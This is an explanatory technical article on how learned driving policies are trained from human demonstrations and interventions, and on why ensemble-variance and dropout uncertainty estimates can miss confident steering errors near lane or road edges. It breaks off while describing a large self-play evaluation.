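# Confident errors near the road edge: when a learned driving policy is wrong and does not ask for help

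## How a driving policy learns from people and asks them for help

A driving policy is a function that turns what a vehicle observes into steering and acceleration. In a learned policy, this function is usually a neural network whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules written by an engineer. Often, a computer records a person driving to provide these examples. Later, the person may supervise the policy as it drives and take over when it goes wrong, which provides more examples. Because this supervision is tiring, some systems request help only when an estimate of the policy's own uncertainty passes a threshold. If the policy is wrong but the estimate stays low, the system does not request help. The resulting harm depends on how much room the vehicle has left, and there is little at the edge of a lane or road.

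### Copying a driver

Imitation learning trains a policy to act as an expert does. The expert is a person or, in many experiments, a well-trained program standing in for one. Behaviour cloning is the simplest imitation learning method, and a driving task in *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) shows how it works. A car has to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane, one-way road without leaving the road. At each moment the policy receives seven numbers: the car's distance from the median, its orientation, its speed, its distance to each edge of the lane, and the distance to the next obstacle in each lane. It returns a steering angle and a speed. An expert drives, and the recording yields 10,000 pairs, each with an observation and the action the expert took. Training then adjusts the network's weights until its output for each recorded observation is close to the recorded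 action.

So far this is ordinary curve fitting, which assumes that training cases and the cases met in use come from the same source. Driving breaks this assumption because the policy's steering affects what it observes next. Suppose the cloned policy turns the wheel slightly too little in a bend. The car then runs somewhat nearer the edge than the expert usually drove. The recording holds few observations from there and few examples of the correction that would bring the car back, so the network extrapolates from driving near the centre. If it extrapolates poorly, the car moves further out, where the recording may hold no observations.

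Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a cloned policy's expected number of errors over a drive of T steps can grow as T²ε, where ε is the probability that the policy errs in a state drawn from the expert's own driving. The first error can happen at any of the T steps, and it can leave the policy in unfamiliar states for up to T further steps. If errors had no effect on later steps, the expected number would be only Tε. With ε at 0.001 and a drive of 100 steps, Tε is 0.1 errors, while T²ε allows as many as 10.

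That is a worst case, and later theoretical results vary. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reviews work in which errors seem to compound less when states and actions are discrete. Steering is continuous, though, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that the error can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in stable systems, meaning roughly those in which small disturbances die out by themselves. The same paper finds that expert data with good coverage avoids the problem. In driving, that data has to include places where a competent driver hardly ever goes.

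### Showing the policy how to recover

Engineers had noticed the gap long before this theory existed. At the end of the 1980s Dean Pomerleau, at Carnegie Mellon University, built ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted van from a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels. Pomerleau points out in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that a person who keeps to the middle of the road never shows the network how to return there. To create the missing examples, he used software that shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, in which the van appeared to be as much as 1.25 metres to one side and as much as 6 degrees off course. For each new image, a simple steering model computed the direction that would bring the van back to the point ahead that the driver had been heading for. With these extra images, the network learned a road in about five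 minutes while a person drove along it at roughly 4 miles per hour.

A quarter of a century later, a group at the chip maker NVIDIA did much the same with a far larger network. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) mounted three cameras behind the windscreen. The left and right cameras supplied views from beside the car's true position, and the group simulated further shifts by transforming the images. They labelled each shifted view with a steering command that would return the car to the right position and heading in two seconds. Like Pomerleau, they did this because a network that learns only from the human's own driving lets the car drift slowly off the road. In their simulator, a departure of more than one metre from the lane centre counted as a human intervention. On a typical road test in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98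 per cent of the time, not counting lane changes and turns.

The method works only when someone can compute the right way back to the centre of the lane. Geometry is enough to compute this in an empty lane, but in traffic it also depends on other road users. The transformed images are least accurate for things that stand up from the ground, such as other cars, because the transformation treats everything below the horizon as flat. The designer also has to guess in advance which displacements will occur.

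DAgger (dataset aggregation) avoids the guess by letting the policy drive and seeing where it goes. Ross and colleagues begin with a round of ordinary cloning. In every later round, the current policy drives, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action he or she would have taken there. The algorithm adds these pairs to the existing data and trains a new policy on the whole set. If the old policy drifted to the road edge, the new training set includes those states and the actions the expert would have taken to steer back.

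One test used a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. Cloning did not improve with more laps from the human expert, because the laps were alike and showed no recoveries. With DAgger, which added one lap of about 1,000 labelled images per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. DAgger's guarantee replaces cloning's T²ε with uTε, where ε is now the error rate on the states that the learners themselves reach, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the gain over cloning is large. But if a wrong turn of the wheel leaves the car in a ditch, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is then no better than cloning's.

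### Who decides when the person takes over

DAgger is difficult for a human expert. In its pure form, the person turns a steering wheel that has no effect on the car, because the policy is driving. Kelly and colleagues argue that people need to feel the vehicle respond to steer well. If control instead alternates at random between person and policy, which DAgger also permits, the person experiences something like a lag in the controls and begins to overcorrect. Much of the labelling is also wasted. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, observe that DAgger collects labels for states that neither the expert nor a good policy would ever visit.

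Later methods therefore collect interventions, stretches in which the expert has the controls alone. The question is then who starts them.

In human-gated learning, the person decides when to take over. HG-DAgger, developed by Kelly and colleagues, starts each drive with the policy in control. On their test car, the expert took over by turning the wheel and handed back control by pressing a button. Only the expert's actions between those two moments went into the training data. In simulation, HG-DAgger's policies improved faster and more steadily than those from DAgger or cloning, on both collisions and road departures. The study counted a road departure whenever the car's centre of mass left the road. DAgger's results became erratic in the later rounds. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the perceived lag caused this, which is plausible, but they did not test it separately. The comparison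 is based on eight obstacle layouts.

Learning from takeovers requires someone to watch the whole drive and be ready to intervene, even during long stretches in which nothing happens. Spencer and colleagues claim only that letting this person choose when to take over makes the burden lighter. People also often step in late, and *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) points out that a late takeover makes it hard to tell which of the preceding actions provoked it. Ordinary drivers intervene inconsistently, which is why *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) rules out interactive imitation learning for a driving function meant for the general public.

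In robot-gated learning, the system decides when to ask for help, and the person may attend to something else until it does. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes two rules that such a system needs. The first uses the current state and the policy's intended action to decide whether to call the expert. The second applies while the expert is driving, and returns control when the policy's proposed action is close enough to the expert's. Most of the difficulty in this subject arises because the first rule has to work without knowing what the expert would do.

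Researchers disagree about whether robot-gating spares the person effort. Cai and colleagues present it as a relief from continuous monitoring. Spencer and colleagues call it burdensome, because steering for a few moments at unpredictable times is harder than steering for an uninterrupted stretch. They disagree partly because they have different designs in mind. Spencer and colleagues object to control that switches back and forth from one sample to the next, but a rule for handing back control can leave the expert in charge for longer. The experiments of Cai and colleagues cannot settle the question, because their experts were trained networks. The experiments count the steps in which an expert was involved, but they don't measure how bored a person gets while monitoring or how startled they are by a sudden request for help.

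### The MetaDrive simulator

Those experiments took place mostly in MetaDrive, an open-source driving simulator that Li, Peng and colleagues (*MetaDrive*, 2021) built for research on learned policies. It assembles roads from blocks such as straights, curves, ramps and roundabouts, so researchers can train a policy on some maps and test it on others. It gives up photographic realism to run faster.

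In the standard set-up, the policy receives distance readings rather than camera images. There are 240 of them, arranged like those of a laser scanner with a range of 50 metres, and they show how near the closest obstacle is in each direction. The policy also receives the vehicle's own state, including its steering, heading, speed and relative distance to the left and right boundaries, and the relative positions of the next checkpoints on the route. In the version Cai and colleagues use, these inputs total 259 numbers. When a policy drifts towards the road edge in MetaDrive, its inputs therefore include the shrinking distance to that edge, whether or not the network uses it. A real car would have to estimate that distance from its sensors, and could get it wrong.

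The policy returns two numbers, a₁ and a₂, each between −1 and 1. According to MetaDrive's *Action and Policy*, a page of the simulator's documentation, they become physical controls as follows:

- steering angle = a₁ × the vehicle's maximum steering angle
- engine force = a₂ × the maximum engine force, if a₂ is positive
- brake force = −a₂ × the maximum brake force, if a₂ is negative

An output of (0.1, −0.5) turns the wheels to a tenth of their full angle and brakes at half strength. The difference between a policy's action and an expert's is the distance between two such pairs. The same difference can be harmless in the middle of a wide road but serious near the edge.

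Results from Cai and colleagues also suggest how much interventions help in this simulator. A policy cloned from 2,000 expert actions reached its destination in 33 per cent of test drives. A policy trained with HG-DAgger did so in 61 per cent, using about 900 expert actions, though the expert had to monitor 2,000 steps to supply them. The expert network succeeded in 84 per cent. These success rates are for whole drives on maps with traffic and obstacles, and they do not show how many failures happened at the road's edge.

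### Missed requests and false requests

A rule for requesting help can fail through a missed request, where the system needs help but does not ask, or a false request, where it asks without needing help. Cai and colleagues show one of each in recordings from MetaDrive, using a rule that calls the expert when the spread of actions across an ensemble of networks exceeds a fixed threshold. In the missed request, the car ahead swerved to the right and the expert judged that an intervention was necessary, but the spread stayed below the threshold. In the false request, the spread rose above the threshold while the policy was handling a curve correctly. Cai and colleagues use these examples to motivate their proposed method, and the examples do not show how often either error occurs. The missed request also involved another vehicle, not a road edge.

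When the rule compares a single score with a threshold, reducing missed requests tends to increase false ones. In an invented example, the policy needs help in 20 of 1,000 states. With a high threshold, the system might ask for help in 30 states and be right in 10 of them, which leaves 10 missed requests and 20 false ones. With a lower threshold, it might ask in 150 states and may catch 18 of the 20, but also make 132 false requests. Lowering the threshold can only add requests, so missed requests fall or stay level while false ones rise or stay level. A single threshold could avoid both errors if every state that needed help scored higher than every state that did not. The tradeoff is worst when a dangerous state has a very low score, because a threshold low enough to catch it also triggers a request in every harmless state that scores higher.

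A good setting for the request rule also may not stay good as training continues. *Reward-DAgger* (2026), a robot-gated method, is motivated by the problem that developers have to retrain or recalibrate the rule as the policy learns.

Igbinedion (2023), in *Learning When to Ask for Help*, measured how penalising calls to a simulated expert affected robots that navigate indoors. A trained network decided when to call the expert. With no penalty, the expert supplied 71 per cent of the actions and the robot reached its goal in 96 per cent of trials. A moderate penalty cut the expert's share to 30 per cent and success to 91 per cent. Under the heaviest penalty, the expert's share was 13 per cent and success fell to 62 per cent, not far above the 52 per cent that the robot achieved alone. The study did not count missed and false requests separately, but the pattern suggests that the moderate penalty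 removed mostly needless calls and the heavy one removed calls that the robot needed.

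## What an uncertainty estimate measures and how it triggers a request

A request rule compares a score with a threshold, and the score usually comes from the policy's own networks. Engineers call this score the policy's uncertainty. In most of these systems, it measures how much several versions of the policy differ in the actions they output for the current state. Reading it as the chance that the policy is about to make a mistake requires further assumptions.

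### Lack of data and noise in the data

*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) distinguishes two types of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model, and enough data would remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the observations. Suppose the policy's observation was the same at 100 moments in a recording, and the expert steered 0.05 at half of them and 0.15 at the other half. More recordings would reduce epistemic uncertainty by estimating the average of 0.10 more precisely, but they would not narrow the aleatoric scatter around it.

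*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from driving. Epistemic uncertainty is high on an uncommon road layout or when another driver behaves unusually, and it falls as the policy encounters more such cases. At a junction with an obstructed view, the policy remains uncertain however many similar junctions it has crossed, because it cannot see whether a car is coming.

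The boundary between the two types depends on what the vehicle can sense. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classification, points out that engineers can reduce supposedly irreducible noise by measuring more features. If the expert in the example steered 0.15 whenever a cyclist was alongside, but the policy's sensors missed cyclists, a sensor that detected them would let the policy learn the pattern behind the scatter. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the division into two types contains contradictions and needs replacing.

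That dispute does not have to be settled to write a request rule, because a person may be useful in either case. Someone who can see the cyclist can help even where more of the same kind of data could not. Abouelazm and colleagues therefore request advice when either estimate is high. The ensemble rules described below use only the disagreement between networks, which their designers treat as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

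### Ensemble variance

To compute ensemble variance, developers train M networks for the same task. The networks end up different because training starts from different random weights, and sometimes also because each network receives its own random sample of the data. In a state s, each network proposes an action aₘ(s). Writing ā(s) for the average proposal, the variance is

V(s) = (1/M) Σ (aₘ(s) − ā(s))²

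Take five networks that steer on MetaDrive's scale from −1 to 1, and a rule that requests help when the variance exceeds 0.001. In two invented states they give these outputs:

| State | Steering outputs | Mean | Variance | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.11, 0.10, 0.09, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00004 | No |
| B | −0.05, 0.02, 0.10, 0.17, 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.0119 | Yes |

Suppose that in state A the expert would steer −0.30, three tenths of the full angle in the opposite direction. The policy is badly wrong, but the variance is 25 times too small to trigger a request. In state B, the policy's average command is also 0.10, but the variance does trigger a request. If the expert would steer 0.10 there too, the request is unnecessary.

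The expert's action does not appear in the formula for V. A little algebra shows what this leaves out. If the expert would take action a*, the average squared difference between the networks' outputs and that action splits into two parts:

(1/M) Σ (aₘ − a*)² = V + (ā − a*)²

In state A the total is 0.16004. The variance V is 0.00004 of it, and the remaining 0.16 is the squared distance between the average output and the expert's action. A computer can calculate V from the networks alone, but it needs the expert's action to calculate the squared distance.

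Statisticians use the term "bias" for the distance that remains after averaging, and *Position* (2025) argues that current estimates of epistemic uncertainty are incomplete because they leave it out. On an artificial dataset with almost no noise, an ensemble with a systematic bias underestimated its epistemic uncertainty and overestimated the noise. A common training method suggests how this can happen. Each network returns a prediction μ and a noise level σ², and training minimises (y − μ)²/σ² + log σ², where y is the correct answer. For a given error, this quantity is smallest when σ² equals the squared error. A network that always errs in the same direction can therefore reduce this quantity by returning a higher noise level.

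*Can we trust our models?* (2026) argues that the verdict is too sweeping and that the estimates can be trusted locally when a model meets a calibration condition. But by its theorem, a model that meets this condition cannot express its bias through the spread of its predictions. The two papers therefore agree on the point that matters in state A.

A driving policy usually returns more than one number, so developers also have to choose how to combine the variances. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) averages them. Kelly and colleagues take the square root of the sum of their squares and call the result doubt. With variances of 0.003 for one output and 0.004 for another, the first method gives 0.0035 and the second gives 0.005. A threshold chosen for one system therefore means little in another, and it also depends on the units of each output.

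### Monte Carlo dropout

Training several networks costs time and memory. Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread from one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step, so that the network does not fit its training data too closely. Developers normally stop using it once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, keep it on and run the same input through the network many times, with different units switched off each time. For K runs with outputs aₖ(s) and average ā(s), their estimate for a single output is

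Var(s) ≈ c + (1/K) Σ aₖ(s)² − ā(s)²

The last two terms are the variance of the K outputs. The constant c depends on settings such as the dropout probability and the number of training examples. It is the same in every state, so whether a state triggers a request depends entirely on the variance.

Gal and Ghahramani tested Monte Carlo dropout on measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa, Hawaii, and had several models predict values far outside the period they were trained on. All the models gave implausible values. The ordinary network gave no sign that its prediction was unreliable, while Monte Carlo dropout attached a large uncertainty to its own. A request rule can use that uncertainty as a signal to ask for help, even though the prediction is still bad.

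The method directly measures how much the output changes when parts of the network are missing. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains that the size of the spread depends on the dropout probability, and that the approximation can fail far from the training data. This is a problem for a request rule, which needs the estimate most in states far from that data.

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, compared dropout with ensembles by training models on only eight points from a wavy curve. They compared both methods with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty typically grows away from the data but which becomes too slow on large problems. Ensembles of ten networks matched the Gaussian process better than dropout did, so Menda and colleagues used ensembles from then on. They judged the match by eye after rescaling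 every method's uncertainty to the same total, so the test shows where each estimate rises and falls but not whether its size is right.

### Novelty scores

A novelty score measures how unlike the training data a state is. One simple version takes the distance from the current observation s to the nearest observation sᵢ in the training set:

N(s) = minᵢ ‖s − sᵢ‖

This formula uses neither the policy's action nor the expert's. A policy can be right in a state far from its data and wrong in one it has seen many times. Cai and colleagues add that such scores work poorly when observations contain many numbers. In MetaDrive, for example, most of the policy's inputs are distance readings to obstacles, so a plain distance between two observations would mostly reflect where the other vehicles are. Two states could be almost identical by this measure even if the car is in the middle of the lane in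 one and at the lane's edge in the other.

Hoque and colleagues call ensemble variance "novelty", which can mislead. The name assumes that networks disagree more as a state becomes less like the training data. Menda and colleagues tested this assumption with a simulated pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. Their ten networks agreed near the states in the training set and disagreed further away. But the pendulum's state consists of only two numbers, compared with MetaDrive's 259, and the training labels had no noise.

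### Three rules for handing over control

EnsembleDAgger, the method of Menda and colleagues, decides at every step of training whether the policy or the expert acts. It makes two checks:

- Doubt rule: the ensemble variance must be no greater than a limit χ.
- Discrepancy rule: the squared difference between the ensemble's average action and the expert's action must be no greater than a limit τ.

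The policy acts only if it passes both the doubt rule and the discrepancy rule. In state A, it easily passes the doubt rule. But if τ is 0.01, for example, it fails the discrepancy rule because its squared difference from the expert is 0.16, so the expert drives. In state B, the variance is high enough to fail the doubt rule, so the expert drives whatever the discrepancy.

The discrepancy rule catches the confident error, but it needs the expert's action. When the doubt rule fails, the expert takes over and no comparison is needed. Confident errors can occur only in states where the doubt rule passes, and there the system has to find out what the expert would do. A car with no expert on hand can use only the doubt rule, and in state A it would steer 0.10. Menda and colleagues are open about this requirement. They designed the rule to make training safer and say they were not trying to ask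 the expert fewer questions during a drive. They also left open how to choose χ and τ.

Each time the person takes over in an HG-DAgger training drive, the computer records the ensemble's doubt. Kelly and colleagues set the doubt threshold to the average of the last quarter of these records. They leave out the earlier ones because those come from less trained policies, which resemble the final policy less. After training, the system can apply the threshold without an expert. If the ensemble's doubt exceeds it, the system can pass control to a more cautious controller.

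Because the threshold is the average doubt score at the takeovers used to set it, at least one of those takeovers must fall below it, on the side the rule treats as safe, unless all the scores are equal. Suppose the last quarter of the record holds four takeovers, at doubts of 0.002, 0.004, 0.005 and 0.013. The threshold is then 0.006, and three of the four takeovers fall below it. The finished policy has since learned from those corrections and may behave well in the same states. But each takeover below the threshold is a case where the person's judgement and the doubt score differed during training.

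ThriftyDAgger, from Hoque and colleagues, sets its threshold according to how much help is available. The user chooses a budget, such as requests in 1 per cent of time steps, and the computer ranks all the states the policy has visited so far by their ensemble variance. The threshold is the variance that only the top 1 per cent exceed. After 10,000 states, it would lie just below the hundredth highest variance. ThriftyDAgger can also request help based on a separate estimate of whether the task will fail, but the variance threshold works without it.

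In a simulated task in which a robot arm threads a ring over a cylinder, the novelty gate triggered requests in 1.15 per cent of steps, close to the 1 per cent budget. The budget controls the person's workload well, but it does not depend on how many states are dangerous. If the policy needs help in 5 per cent of states, a gate with a 1 per cent budget will miss most of them, even if it ranks states perfectly. The gate will also still mark about 1 per cent of states as novel when the policy no longer makes errors.

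ThriftyDAgger can start a request without knowing the expert's action. It needs that action only to end the request, when the expert is already driving, because control returns to the robot only when the robot's action is close to the expert's. An unsupervised car could therefore use this novelty gate or HG-DAgger's threshold to call for help. Neither can detect the error in state A, because both receive the same uncertainty estimate, 0.00004.

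### The argument for asking when uncertain

Someone who relies on such a rule is making an argument, even if it stays unstated. Cai and colleagues identify part of it when they write that earlier methods assume frequent mistakes in novel states and more competence in familiar ones. Menda and colleagues list several of their own assumptions openly. Put together, the argument needs four premises:

1. The policy's mistakes happen mainly in unfamiliar states.
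2. The uncertainty estimate rises in unfamiliar states.
3. A threshold on the estimate can separate the states in which the policy drives safely from those in which it does not.
4. The estimate crosses the threshold early enough for someone to take over and recover.

The case for linking mistakes to unfamiliar states is stronger than state A may suggest. The drift of cloned policies already suggests that errors are more common where data is scarce. Menda and colleagues add that careful experts stay away from danger, so their recordings contain few states close to a failure. An unfamiliar state is therefore more likely to be dangerous, and high uncertainty suggests both that the policy lacks examples and that there is little room for error. This reasoning is attractive for lane keeping. If the policy drifts outwards into states that the recordings hardly cover, its networks should begin to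 disagree just as the safety margin shrinks, and nobody has to supply a map of hazards or a model of how the vehicle moves.

This reasoning depends on what is in the training set, however, and methods that teach recovery change it. Pomerleau's shifted images, DAgger's labels and HG-DAgger's interventions all deliberately add states near the edge. Once the networks have trained on these states, the variance there should fall, even though the margin for error is just as small. The lower variance is justified if the networks have also learned to steer back correctly, but agreement between them cannot establish that they have.

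In some tasks, the familiarity of a state does not indicate its safety at all. Menda and colleagues and Hoque and colleagues mention bottlenecks, places the expert has to pass through with little room for error. Putting the ring over the cylinder is one, and it occurs in every successful demonstration. On the road, a narrow lane between barriers would be another. Menda and colleagues concede that their doubt rule permits arbitrarily large errors in sufficiently familiar states, and they leave this "conflation of safety and familiarity" for later work to fix.

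Within those limits, their experiments favour the doubt rule. On the pendulum, they set both rules to approve the same share of states. The doubt rule approved states close to the training data, while the discrepancy rule also approved scattered states where an unreliable policy happened to agree with the expert. On the HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the doubt rule produced a better policy than the discrepancy rule for the same loss in the joint score of policy and expert. That result counts against the idea that comparison with an expert is always the better signal. However, the score measured how far the robot ran, and the task had no strict definition of an unsafe state.

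Kelly and colleagues provide the best driving evidence that a threshold on doubt can separate safer states from riskier ones. In simulation, they started their finished policy from states on either side of the learned threshold. Starts on the low-doubt side led to 12 times fewer collisions per metre and 20 times fewer road departures. In all the starts, the car was moving at 4 to 5 metres per second and pointing no more than 15 degrees off course, so the difference does not come from comparing ordinary driving with hopeless positions. They also used doubt to map free and blocked space around the car in 40 random obstacle layouts, and the learned threshold was close to the best available. On an example map, tripling the threshold marked dangerous areas as safe, and cutting it to a third marked safe areas as dangerous.

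This is a serious argument for someone designing a real system, because a signal that identifies states with a road-departure rate 20 times higher is useful even if some departures still begin in low-doubt states. The signal takes little extra computation once the ensemble exists, and it needs no expert. But an average over many states can be very good even when a few low-doubt states contain confident errors, so the result supports a weaker version of the threshold premise than the one an unsupervised car would rely on.

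Asking for help also improves results in practice. With only the novelty gate, Hoque and colleagues' robot succeeded in 49 of 100 trials alone and in 18 of 20 when it could request help. The complete method, which adds the estimate of task failure, succeeded in 73 of 100 alone and 20 of 20 with help. Abouelazm and colleagues trained a policy to cross junctions in CARLA, a driving simulator, and let it ask a rule-based driver for advice during training only. In traffic at three quarters of the maximum density, this advice raised the policy's success rate from 67 to about 74 per cent. The gain almost disappeared when each request brought one step of advice instead of five, which suggests that the length of the help matters as well as its timing. The policy controlled only acceleration and braking while a separate controller steered, so the study provides little evidence about drifting out of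 a lane.

The premise about timing has had the least attention in these studies, but Lee, Saigol and Theodorou (2018) accounted for it when choosing a threshold in *Safe end-to-end imitation learning for model predictive control*. They trained a network with Monte Carlo dropout to steer a simulated one-fifth-scale rally car from camera images, then placed an unfamiliar kind of obstacle on the track. They tried many thresholds, giving each trial a point for every step that the network drove and a large bonus if the car completed the task. Trials with too high a threshold missed the bonus because the expert took over too late to avoid the obstacle, while those with too low a threshold earned fewer points because the expert took over early.

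The method found a threshold at which the car handed over in time, but Lee and colleagues report that uncertainty rose "far later than would be ideal", and they suggest predicting the rise in advance, especially for fast driving. Their expert was a program that had full information about the car's state and updated its commands at least 40 times a second. A person called from another task would need longer to respond. When Gal and Ghahramani proposed passing uncertain cases to a human, one of their examples was a post office sorting letters, which can wait for a clerk. The rally car was travelling at 5 metres per second, so it would have gone another 5 metres for each second between the request and the first correction.

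## What counts as a low-uncertainty failure and what has been observed

The rally car's uncertainty did rise before it reached the unfamiliar obstacle, only later than its designers wanted. In a low-uncertainty failure, the estimate stays below the threshold although the policy's action is unsafe, so the system makes no request. An action is unsafe if continuing with it would take the vehicle into a collision, or over the edge of its lane or road, before anyone could correct the course. There are four possible outcomes:

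| | Estimate below the threshold | Estimate above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Action safe** | No request, and none needed | False request |
| **Action unsafe** | Low-uncertainty failure | Justified request |

A wrong action is not always unsafe. In state A from earlier, five networks agree on steering about 0.10, but the expert would steer −0.30. If the car is in the middle of a wide, empty road, a moment of this steering is wrong but safe, because it moves the car only slightly sideways and the policy or a person can still correct it. If the car is 20 centimetres from the edge and already turning towards it, the same five outputs are a low-uncertainty failure. Both cases have the same variance and the same distance from the expert's action, and differ only in how much room the car has left.

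The table classifies single moments, but a person may be needed before any action becomes unsafe. If a lane narrows ahead and the policy cannot handle the narrow part, it should request help on the approach, while it is still steering well. A missed request can therefore begin some seconds before the low-uncertainty failure it leads to, and a justified request can come too late to help.

These failures can be counted as a share of low-uncertainty states or as a share of all unsafe actions, and the two rates are easy to confuse. Suppose a policy passes through 1,000 states, its action is unsafe in 20 of them, and its uncertainty estimate is below the threshold in 900. If 8 of the unsafe actions fall among those 900, the policy is wrong in less than 1 per cent of low-uncertainty states, but the rule has missed 40 per cent of the unsafe actions. A passenger deciding whether to trust a system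 that has not asked for help needs the first rate, while an engineer assessing how much danger the rule removes needs the second.

### Unfamiliar states, noise and badly set thresholds

A low-uncertainty failure is one that happens while the policy's uncertainty estimate is low. It can also be a failure in an unfamiliar state, meaning one far from the training data, because the estimate can be low there too.

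An experiment with other road users shows how hard it can be to keep these apart. Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Failure Detection for Motion Prediction of Autonomous Driving*, trained five networks to predict whether a road user at a junction would go straight, turn left, turn right or stop. The training recordings came from one junction in China, and the tests included junctions in Bulgaria and the United States. One of their scores, total entropy, measures how evenly the networks' averaged prediction is spread over the four manoeuvres. Another, mutual information, is the total entropy minus the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions, which leaves the part that comes from disagreement between networks. The average scores were:

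| Junction | Total entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| China (familiar) | 0.318 | 0.068 |
| Bulgaria (unfamiliar) | 0.299 | 0.100 |
| United States (unfamiliar) | 0.429 | 0.148 |

The networks' predictions had slightly lower total entropy at the Bulgarian junction than at the one they had trained on, but higher mutual information. A wrong prediction at the Bulgarian junction would be a failure in an unfamiliar state, and whether it was also a low-uncertainty failure could depend on which of these uncertainty scores the system used.

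Noise in the expert's actions raises a similar difficulty. In the earlier example of the cyclist the sensors miss, networks that learn from enough recordings will all output about 0.10, the average of the expert's two responses, so their variance will be low. If that output takes the car too close to the cyclist, a policy whose rule uses only ensemble variance won't ask for help. With a rule that also estimates this noise, like the one Abouelazm and colleagues used at junctions, it might ask for help in the same state. So it makes little sense to call a state a low-uncertainty failure without naming the uncertainty estimate and the threshold.

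Whether a failure counts as low-uncertainty depends on the threshold, which a developer can change. Suppose an unsafe state has a variance of 0.0009 and the threshold is 0.001. This is a low-uncertainty failure by the definition, but a slightly lower threshold would catch it. Catching state A would take a threshold below 0.00004. The two cases differ in how many safe states score at least as high as the unsafe one. If 1 per cent of safe states have a variance above 0.0009, the developer can catch the first failure with few false requests and probably chose the threshold badly. If 60 per cent of safe states have a variance above 0.00004, catching state A means calling a person for most of the drive. There is no sharp line between these cases, because where to draw it depends on how many false requests people will tolerate.

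### The MetaDrive comparison

Cai and colleagues plotted ensemble variance alongside the expert's interventions for two drives in MetaDrive, one by a novice policy and one by a proficient policy. The missed request described earlier is step B in these plots, and a safety violation followed it. The false request is step D.

No single threshold can fix both errors, because the variance is higher at step D than at step B. A threshold that changes as the policy learns might fix both, and Cai and colleagues argue for this kind of rule.

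The example may not carry over to road edges, though. The danger at step B is a car turning in front, which the policy has to anticipate from another driver's behaviour. A road edge does not move, and the policy's inputs in MetaDrive include the distance to the lane boundaries. An ensemble that fails to react to a turning car may still react as its own car gets closer to the road edge.

The plotted curves are also running averages over 20 steps, while the request rule uses the variance at each step. Cai and colleagues used a threshold of 0.001 in MetaDrive. If the variance were 0.011 at one step and near zero at the other 19, the rule would call the expert at that step, but the average would be about 0.00055, which is below the threshold. A brief request at step B could therefore be invisible on the smoothed curve, though a one-step spike might not have come early enough to help.

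In the human-gated part of training, the expert program intervenes when the squared difference between its action and the policy's exceeds a limit. Its interventions therefore show where it disagreed with the policy, rather than where a person would have judged the situation dangerous. A person might have tolerated some of those differences and taken over at other moments because the situation looked risky.

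Cai and colleagues also measured how often the policy differed from the expert in what they call safety-critical states. They count a state as safety-critical if the expert's action has a norm above 0.5, where the norm is

√(steering² + throttle²)

They intend this to pick out sharp turns and sudden braking. The formula also picks out hard acceleration on an open road, since a throttle of 0.6 with no steering has a norm of 0.6. It leaves out gentle corrections: in state A, the expert's steering of −0.30 would make the state safety-critical only if the expert was also accelerating or braking at more than 0.4 of full strength. A car a few centimetres from the edge that needs a small, steady correction could be in great danger without counting as safety-critical.

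Cai and colleagues plotted the share of the states that counted in which the squared difference between the two actions exceeded their limit. During training, this share fell more slowly with EnsembleDAgger and ThriftyDAgger than with their own method, AIM, which learns to predict when an expert would intervene. The uncertainty methods also called the expert more often over the first 4,000 steps. They conclude that fixed uncertainty thresholds lead to too few requests for help when safety is at risk.

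That is a reasonable reading, but the plot does not measure it directly. The share of deviating states shows how well each policy has learned to match the expert, but not the variance in those states. A policy could deviate in a high-variance state where the system did ask for help, or it could keep deviating because earlier requests had brought in less useful examples. A count of low-uncertainty failures would include only the states where the policy deviates and the variance is below the threshold.

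### Failure rates from the least to the most uncertain drives

The best evidence for uncertainty estimates comes from a much larger set of simulated drives. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy by self-play, in which many vehicles in the same scene all use the policy being trained. The policy learned from rewards for reaching its goal and penalties for failures, not from an expert's actions. During training, half of the vehicles also earned a reward for making their neighbours more uncertain, which exposed the policy to difficult encounters. In the evaluation, every vehicle tried to drive well.

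Marvi and colleagues estimated uncertainty from five passes through the network with dropout switched on. They added the passes' disagreement over which action to take to their disagreement over how well the drive was likely to go. They then ranked about 113,000 drives by single vehicles, on 10,000 maps taken from real traffic recordings, from least to most uncertain and split them into ten equal groups. They counted a drive as a failure if the vehicle collided, left the road or did not finish.

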